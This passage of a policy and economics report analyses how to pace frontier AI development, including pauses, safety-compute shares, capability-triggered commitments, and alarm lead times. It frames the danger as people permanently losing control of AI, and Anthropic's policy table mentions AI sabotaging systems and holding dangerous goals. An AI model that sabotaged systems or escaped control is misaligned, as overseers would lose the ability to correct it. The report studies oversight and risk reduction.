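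Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, more than 100 other employees are following, and smaller research projects continue.

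The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives regulators four options. Its writers are forecasters who expect AI to improve itself quickly.

| Option | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
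| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Under 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors have to estimate the risk, and companies will press them for low numbers |

The group prefers the risk limit, partly because it would slow companies late in the process, when haste is most dangerous and AI is capable enough to help with safety research. But the group also wants trials of all four options now, because a government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the point for action after AI has passed it.

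### State risk, step risk and safety knowledge

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses calculations to address this dispute in two papers. Both cover the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a speed of

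φ(F) × √(computing power for capability research),

where φ grows tenfold over the period because better AI does faster research. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast later. The company needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

Safety research builds knowledge, S. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety, S grows each month by

σ × (½ + ½√(s/5%)).

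Here σ is the productivity of safety research, which Gan sets at 0.086. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns by watching the models it has released. The other half depends on dedicated computing power, which has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share from 5% to 20% makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard rate combines these quantities:

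λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state risk for each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and k is the step risk for each advance, both from the last section. The catastrophe in both papers is people permanently losing control of AI. Knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion. At the usual 5% share, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

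Suppose a level of capability carries a state hazard of 1% a month, and passing through it adds a step hazard of 2% at any speed. A company that takes three months adds 5% to the cumulative hazard, while one that takes six months adds 8%. Slowing down therefore increases the hazard unless the company learns something in the extra time. If it learns enough to halve both hazards, taking six months adds only 4%.

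Gan may be too optimistic about fast progress. In these papers, step risk depends only on how far capability moves. If faster progress also makes each step more dangerous, as the last section suggested, slowing down reduces step risk too.

### The case for front-loading

The first paper asks how to divide the computing power when a regulator will let customers lose only a limited amount of service. The limit is 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan finds that the company should front-load its safety work, so that the ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls over time. The ratio rises instead only if

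growth rate of σ > λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2) × speed,

where A is all the hazard still to come, G is the growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate and μ measures how much better service gets as AI improves.

Three terms in the formula favour an early start. Knowledge gained early protects people from more of the remaining danger (λ/A). A given share of the computing power serves customers better later, when the company has more chips (G/2) and better models (the last term), so diverting it to safety early sacrifices less. Only discounting favours delay. In Gan's scenario, the growth of computing power minus discounting is 5.5% a month, so a late start could make sense only if the productivity of safety research grew faster than that.

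Gan calculates that the productivity of safety research would have to rise at least 3.2-fold over the takeoff period for the ratio to rise at any point. Putting the full-speed hazards into the formula suggests that the required increase is about 16-fold, so AI that made safety research ten times as productive, as it does capability research in the model, would not be enough.

The table gives the results, with Gan's capability milestones converted to months.

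| Plan | Share of computing power for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by month 15 | 51% |

If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%. This is the same result as before, since the plan cuts the cumulative hazard by about half in both cases, because Gan multiplies every hazard by the same factor to get from one case to the other.

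"Early" also covers a long time in this model, since the two-stage plan keeps its high safety share for the first 12 months, or two thirds of the takeoff period. The computing used for safety quadruples during those months because the company's stock of chips is growing. The plan is mainly meant to get safety work finished before the last three months, when three quarters of the danger arrives, rather than to rush it at the start.

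The growth models in the last section favour more safety spending later, as people get richer. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion from three assumptions: losing a unit of service harms customers equally at every date, danger ends when the takeoff period does, and learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. The last assumption seems doubtful for research that needs large experiments. If additional chips help safety research as much as they help customers, growth in computing power is no longer a reason to start early, though the other two reasons remain.

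The safety computing could also come from capability research, which would slow progress. At this budget, that option improves the best plan by less than one percentage point. However, a company that gives more than about 64% of its computing power to research would lose less by taking the safety computing from there. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though that share includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models.

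### Learning first, then catching up

A regulator might instead want to promise that the danger will never exceed some limit and that the slowdown won't last too long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests a monthly hazard limit of 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also lets no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

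The first step is to find out how much knowledge this requires:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. This one would make a catastrophe very likely within weeks.)
2. That is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. In units of S, it needs ln 57, or 4.05.
3. With all computing power in safety research, learning is 2.74 times as fast as usual, which adds 0.236 to S each month. One halving takes 2.9 months.
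4. The whole task takes 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 it may lose. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises. The true threshold is higher, because a company that spends everything on safety makes no progress on capability.

Gan's plan is to do safety research first and then resume the normal path of development. For 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and does not advance capability. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips, so the capability research that would have taken 50% of its computing power takes only 12.5%. The company can then follow its original path exactly one year late while continuing to use the other 87.5% for safety.

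This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. It leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity. But customers get nothing for two and a half years. Gan's model takes the growth of computing power as given, but a real company with no sales would struggle to pay for the chips the plan depends on. A milder version has 7.5 months of learning and then gives customers 39% of the computing power. It leaves an 8% risk, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

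By the same measure, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would remove about 11% of later hazard at the usual safety share, or 23% if all the computing power for capability research moved to safety. Either reduction would be useful but small compared with the 5.8 halvings in the scenario.

### When a later pause is better

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a reason to delay the pause. As Gan describes it, Bostrom's model has several phases, and a later pause can be more useful because researchers then have stronger AI models to work with. Amodei makes much the same point in his remark about bacteria.

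Gan derives an exact condition for this. Compare a pause starting at date t₁ with an equally long one starting later, at t₂, and suppose that the company follows the same path of development after either. The later pause leaves less total danger if

∫ from t₂ to T of λ(e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)) du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(1 − e^(−z₁)) du + E₂ − E₁.

Here λ is the hazard at each date u without a pause, and T is the end of the takeoff period. z₁ and z₂ are the extra knowledge from each pause that is still useful at date u, and E₁ and E₂ are the hazards during the pauses themselves. The left side is the additional protection from the later pause once it has happened. The right side is the protection that people go without while waiting for it, plus any added danger from pausing with a more capable model in use.

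Gan applies this to a 12-month pause in which all the computing power for capability research moves to safety. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

| Rise in safety productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 15% |
| Threefold | All | 0 | 15% |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
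| Threefold | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

In these examples, waiting is justified only if tools improve and early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting gains only about three percentage points over an immediate pause. Capability has covered less than a fifth of its range by month 9.2, so this gives little support to a company that wants to race almost to the end before it pauses. In the version with constant productivity, a pause at the usual safety share does more harm than good if it starts after month 15.9, because by then the current model is already dangerous and little danger is left to prevent.

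However, a limit on monthly hazard can force the pause to start later. In the version with rising productivity and fading knowledge, a limit of 0.15 a month permits only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8. The company learns too little from an earlier pause to protect people from the final models, and it breaks the limit before a later one starts.

Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire if chips pile up during them and progress is extremely fast afterward. In Gan's model, fast progress after a pause helps, because the company spends less time at the dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. I would not rely on this result, since it follows from the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one.

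The two papers also bear on the AI Futures Project's preference for a risk limit. Gan tested several rules under ten versions of how safety research works. Minimum shares of computing power lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The risk limit's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. It works best when safety research gets more productive as AI improves, which is what the AI Futures Project expects, and can increase the risk when it doesn't. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and a rule restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8, because both keep people exposed for longer.

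### A speed limit that changes with what people learn

A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is could use an adaptive speed limit instead of choosing a date. The limit caps how much the technology may grow in a given time, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) recommend this approach in *Technology Speed Limits*, which studies a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits.

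Waiting before AI becomes more capable lets people keep the option of stopping. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI above a certain level is disastrous, and that six months of study just below that level would reveal the danger half the time. Having to wait for the study would cut a company's risk from 20% to 10%, because the company could stop if the study revealed the danger.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the company learns and whatever its appetite for risk. It is also the only such rule a regulator would still want to keep after learning more. *Technology Speed Limits* makes a good case for the form of the rule, but a regulator would still have to find the right speed.

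Amodei's waiting period is a rougher version. A 90-day wait would allow at most six generations of self-improving models in 18 months, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 39, which would hardly restrict anything. Neither wait limits how much better each generation may be than the last. A cap on capability would, but a company can obey it only if it can predict what a training run will produce. If a model turns out much stronger than expected, the company can still keep it out of use.

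### How much weight the numbers can bear

Almost all of Gan's inputs are the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, which gave its 75% probability "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers put the danger much lower, with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower probability shrinks every hazard by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best timing, but it does reduce the benefit. At 5%, front-loading lowers the risk by only about 2.4 percentage points.

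A bigger problem is that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project guessed that its risk limit would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect and calculates σ from that. The models can't show that safety research works well, because its effectiveness is one of their assumptions. They are more useful for comparing plans. When Gan varied the productivity and other properties of safety research, a share of computing power chosen in advance did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of those properties. The exception was safety research that also speeds up capabilities, where not knowing the properties could worsen the result by 5.9 percentage points.

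The calculation represents rivals only as a 12-month deadline. If a rival needed six months to catch up instead of 12, the minimum productivity for keeping both promises would rise from 0.57 to 0.72 of the assumed value, and the minimum for learning first would rise from 0.69 to 0.91. Real rivals also react. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but that President Trump rejected it and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back.

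### What an unexpected jump would do

Both papers model capability as a smooth path, so neither covers a sudden jump. The figures below are this report's inferences from Gan's equations, not Gan's own results.

Suppose capability is a tenth of the way along after six months and then jumps to the halfway point. Capability would normally have reached that level in month 15, so the jump is worth nine months of progress. All the step risk of the jump comes at once, and the takeoff period ends in month 11.

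The front-loaded plan is the two-stage one above. The late plan reduces service to customers by the same amount but reverses the order, giving safety 5% in the first 12 months and 21% after that. Each plan can change its safety share either on a fixed date or when capability reaches the level expected in month 12.

| Plan | 75% scenario: no jump | 75% scenario: jump | 25% scenario: no jump | 25% scenario: jump |
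|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 5% for safety | 75% | 95% | 25% | 45% |
| Front-loaded, fixed date | 52% | 84% | 14% | 31% |
| Front-loaded, capability level | 52% | 88% | 14% | 35% |
| Late, fixed date | 69% | 95% | 21% | 45% |
| Late, capability level | 69% | 92% | 21% | 41% |

Front-loading is better with or without the jump. In the 25% scenario, the jump raises front-loading's advantage over the late plan with a fixed date from 7 points to 14. The late plan has done no extra safety work when the jump comes, and the takeoff period ends before the plan's start date.

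The front-loaded plan also has a weakness if the cut in safety work is tied to capability, because the jump then makes the company lower its safety share to 5% just as the danger rises. A company that plans to do less safety work later should therefore make the cut when it has finished specific protections, not when its AI reaches a certain level.

A pause at the start works even better. If Gan's productivity figure is right, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months will have made every later hazard 17 times smaller. A pause scheduled for month nine would begin three months after this jump.

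This all assumes that early knowledge still applies after the jump. If the new AI works so differently that the old safety methods fail, the best plan is the one that does the most safety work afterwards, so a late plan that reacts to capability could beat a front-loaded one that winds down. The results also depend on Gan's assumption that the danger stops when the takeoff period ends. Only because of that assumption, in the 75% scenario with the usual safety share, would a jump straight to the end leave a lower risk (81%) than a jump to the halfway point (95%).

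## Can safety spending wait for a warning?

Gan's plans set the timing of safety work in advance. A funder could instead hold the money until there is a clear sign of danger. This avoids paying for protection against dangers that never appear, but it works only if the sign leaves enough time to build the protection.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a suspected danger has a 50% chance of being real, and a defence that costs $10 million would prevent $30 million of harm if it is. Paying now brings an expected gain of $5 million, which is the $15 million of harm prevented on average minus the cost. But if a year of research will show whether the danger is real, a funder can wait and pay only if it is. Waiting then brings a 50% chance of gaining $20 million, or $10 million on average. Economists call the extra $5 million an option value, the benefit of deciding after learning more.

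Waiting has option value only because the funder can't get the money back. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) makes the same point about factories. A company that can postpone building one should start only if it expects more than a small profit.

A real danger might also arrive before the year of research ends. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth $10 million × (1 − q), which is better than paying now only if q is below one half. The earlier break-even rule gives the same limit, with g equal to 2 because avoiding waste doubles what the money achieves. The best argument for waiting is that a funder can gain by first finding out what a danger looks like, even if they think it quite likely.

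The same reasoning can favour caution. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) applied it to wild land. Nobody can restore a canyon after flooding it, so if people will soon know more about its value, they should build a dam now only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs by some margin.

Publishing an open-weight model is a similar step. Suppose it would bring $10 million of benefits, with a 20% chance of $40 million of harm that nobody can undo. The expected gain is $2 million, so publishing looks worthwhile. If six months of tests would show whether the model would cause this harm, a company that waited would publish only in the 80% of cases where the model is safe. It would gain $8 million on average, minus the cost of the delay, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $6 million.

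Option value therefore favours postponing any irreversible step, whether spending money or releasing a model. Waiting is less risky for the funder if the company also waits, but if the company goes ahead, q rises and the funder has less reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is even a reason to adopt it more slowly. Their argument for delaying the technology doesn't support delaying protection against it.

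Much safety spending is also easier to reverse than spending on a dam. A funder who doesn't know which danger is real loses little by hiring a security engineer early, because the engineer can later work on a different one. Funding a test early is riskier, since a test designed for one kind of model may be useless for the next.

### Promises tied to capability

Companies have tried to get the benefits of waiting by promising in advance what they will do if their AI reaches a certain level. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these if-then commitments because premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. He compares early commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases and keeps improving as it finds faults.

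Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds, each with a plan for the company and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry.

| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are | Show that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
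| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend those protections to more uses | Meet the same standard against well-funded teams |
| Sabotage important systems that rely on it | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Show that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour | Secure models against the strongest attackers and malicious insiders, and show that the models lack dangerous goals |

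According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to its own plan whatever competitors do. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally, because careless developers would then set the pace. The plan and the recommendations differ most in the last row, where the plan consists mostly of goals that, under the policy, are not hard commitments. Reaching that row's threshold therefore starts or speeds up work on protections but doesn't guarantee that they exist.

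Some laws also rely on triggers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the levels. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. A developer can tell before training whether a model will exceed such a threshold. But if software efficiency triples each year, a model trained two years later needs only a ninth of the computing to be equally capable, so it could be as dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

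Companies can also change voluntary promises before they come due. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need the third level, in May 2025, the company had defined capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. The trigger still partly worked, because Anthropic applied the third-level protections when it released the model.

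### How early must the alarm sound?

Suppose capability doubles every d months and a safeguard takes L months to build. During that time, capability doubles L/d times. For the safeguard to be ready when capability reaches a dangerous level, the alarm has to sound at a fraction

2^(−L/d)

of that level. If the safeguard takes 12 months and capability doubles every seven, the fraction is 30%. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR now measures for time horizons, the fraction is 10%.

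Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. For a safeguard that takes a year, the warning has to come when AI can complete 49-hour tasks at the slower rate of progress, or 16-hour tasks at the faster rate. The best public models had already reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, so a funder who accepted that danger level and the faster rate would already be late in starting such a safeguard.

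An alarm set for the slower rate also gives too little warning if progress speeds up. Going from 49 hours to 160 takes 12 months at the slower rate but only about six at the faster one.

A jump uses up warning time in the same way. If capability jumps by four months' worth of progress after the alarm, as it roughly did for Anthropic with Mythos, a 12-month warning shrinks to eight months. A jump of more than 12 months' worth could carry capability from below the alarm to above the danger level, leaving no warning at all. People also need time to notice the signal and agree on what it means. The alarm therefore has to come before the danger by at least

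building time + decision time + the largest jump it should withstand,

all in months of progress at the expected rate. With a year to build, three months to decide and an allowance of four months for a jump, the total is 19 months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the alarm has to sound at less than 3% of the dangerous level.

An alarm set at such a low level will often be wrong, as ecologists find with their warning signs. Many false alarms can still be acceptable. A response that costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm pays for itself if more than one alarm in 20 is real. But a company that has to stop its most profitable work at each alarm will want much better evidence, and probably won't get it in time.

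### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has had the most public test of any trigger. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

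The review also came late, as outside experts were still checking the case for one model when Anthropic already had a much stronger one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an earlier version assessed the report as it stood on April 27 and that its claims don't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7.

Under the July policy, AI can reach the threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or it could bring about "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

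- The company observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. If developers normally increase computing threefold and efficiency threefold in a year, a ninefold gain, twice the rate means an 81-fold gain.
- Automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Setting the baseline is the hardest part of applying Anthropic's threshold. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest such progress it has seen over at least three model generations. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up. If those factors alone had raised progress to 1.3 times the older rate for three generations, the threshold would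 be 2.6 times the older rate. METR's later estimate of 1.9 would then fall well short, but it would almost reach the threshold of 2 that applies if the older rate is the baseline. People who agree on how fast Anthropic is progressing can therefore still disagree about whether it has met the threshold.

The public also knew less than the company did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report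 understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

By November, some had changed their minds or gone further. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On November 9, the company wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements can both be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the trend. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

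Raising the alarm on the basis of a forecast is a sensible response to the lead-time problem. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had sometimes recognised an acceleration only after it had happened, and that much of its evidence lags behind events. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted its predictions for future models from METR's assessment and the filing doesn't give the size or date of the acceleration it expects.

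If the July models had crossed the threshold, the decision came almost four months late. That is slightly longer than one doubling time at METR's current rate, and about a third of the time needed to build a safeguard that takes 12 months. A lower threshold might have given more notice. According to Anthropic, its March 2025 policy had a separate level for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. The 2026 policy has no such level, though Anthropic acknowledges in it that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

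The official warning doesn't seem to have prompted Anthropic's most expensive response either, which was to delay its next training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay on October 26, two weeks before it said it had met the threshold. The article also objects that nobody outside the company can confirm when the run was due to start or judge when the safety work is good enough to end the delay. This is a fair objection to any trigger that a company sets, measures and responds to by itself. Amodei's proposed law would partly address it by placing outside evaluators in every leading company.

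### A shared limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes a limit on development that all leading developers would share, triggered by log-perplexity and other measurements. They would set the next limit each time they reached an agreed safety milestone. OpenAI also wants developers to have common rules, by the time anyone first uses such models, for evaluating them and for attacking the arguments that they are safe.

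A limit like this differs from an alarm because all developers stop there until the safeguard is ready, so they don't have to guess how long it will take. Without a stop, loss would make a poor alarm at the current pace. Loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year, so work on a safeguard that takes 12 months and is needed at a loss of 0.70 would have to start by about 0.86. OpenAI's models are already well below that, at about 0.76.

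Loss has two advantages over most tests. Developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before the later training that draws out a model's abilities, and can often forecast it before a run begins. They also don't need to know in advance which dangerous ability to test for.

Different companies' scores are still hard to compare, and Microsoft's AI chief raises the same objection, according to PYMNTS. A neutral body could solve part of this problem by measuring every developer's loss per character on a secret collection of text. Measuring per character would remove the effect of different ways of splitting text into tokens. The body would still have to choose the text, and the choice matters. For example, OpenAI reports loss on its own code but concedes that this is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

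A harder problem is that a company could stop at the agreed loss and still make its models more capable through later training and longer reasoning. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to detect these gains, and they would have the same weaknesses as ordinary tests.

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. A limit at 0.70 would require companies that don't yet measure loss on the same text to reach agreement within months. The idea is better than the present arrangement, in which each company decides for itself when to worry, but a funder can't yet plan around it.

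### What can money buy after the alarm?

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay to its next training run. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a company with engineers to spare can do a lot of ordinary security work in weeks.

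Anthropic took longer to develop better attacks on its own safeguards. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It had a method in mind but was only moderately confident that it would work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as October 6, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of schedule. The table applies the lead-time formula to this and other cases, with no allowance for jumps or slow decisions.

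| Protection | Time taken | Alarm level if capability doubles every 7 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing ordinary security flaws | About 6 weeks | 87% of the dangerous level | 77% |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 78% | 61% |
| AISI's hardest hacking test | 5 months | 61% | 38% |
| Anthropic's automated attacks on its own filters | 7.5 months | 48% | 24% |
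| A safeguard that takes a year | 12 months | 30% | 10% |
| A successor to reading models' reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

These times all come from organisations that already had skilled staff, so a new group would need longer. The last row matters most to anyone who wants to wait, because nobody can know how early a warning must come if the protection still needs an unknown number of discoveries. The only safe choices in that case are to start the research now or to stop developing more capable AI until the research succeeds. For the first row, waiting is reasonable, provided that the engineers are available when the warning comes.

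### Setting money aside

A funder could commit money in advance and release it when a trigger is met. This removes the time spent raising money and arguing about the budget. If that takes three of the 12 months a safeguard needs, a ready fund shortens the wait to nine. The alarm could then sound as late as 41% of the dangerous level at the slower rate, up from 30%, and 18% at the faster rate, up from 10%.

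The fund does more good if it spends some of the money before any warning. Suppose a $20 million defence takes 12 months to build, and the danger it guards against has a 40% chance of being real. A warning comes only if the danger is real. Spending $4 million now on a design, a small team and tests would cut the work left after a warning from 12 months to four.

| Plan | Expected cost | With 8 months' warning | With 3 months' warning |
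|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | $20 million | Ready | Ready |
| Prepare now, build after the warning | $10.4 million | Ready | 1 month late |
| Do everything after the warning | $8 million | 4 months late | 9 months late |

The $4 million buys the option to build the defence quickly. In this example, it raises the expected cost by only $2.4 million compared with waiting, and the defence is ready eight months sooner. It can't help against a jump that comes with almost no warning, so a funder who thinks such a jump is likely should build everything now. The plan also suits security work or testing much better than basic research, where preparation may be most of the job.

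The trigger needs to be something people can observe without much argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND, drafted mainly by language models under human direction. It suggests reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. It also recommends timing each policy by the evidence that matters to it. For example, help for displaced workers can wait for changes in the job market, while safety measures should respond to what AI can do.

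Their project trigger is clear, but it may come too late for protections that take a long time to put in place. Two working weeks is about 80 hours, one doubling below the 160-hour danger level in the earlier example. At METR's current rate, that doubling would take 3.6 months, while even the prepared plan in the table takes four. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as they happen.

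Computing power is the easiest resource to hold in reserve, because it doesn't have to sit idle. A company can use its chips for capability research until the warning comes and move them to safety research the same day, if it has agreed to this in a contract that an outside body can enforce. People are harder to keep in reserve. A fund can pay security engineers and testers to do useful work elsewhere on condition that they return when called, but it can't create experienced researchers on the day of the warning.
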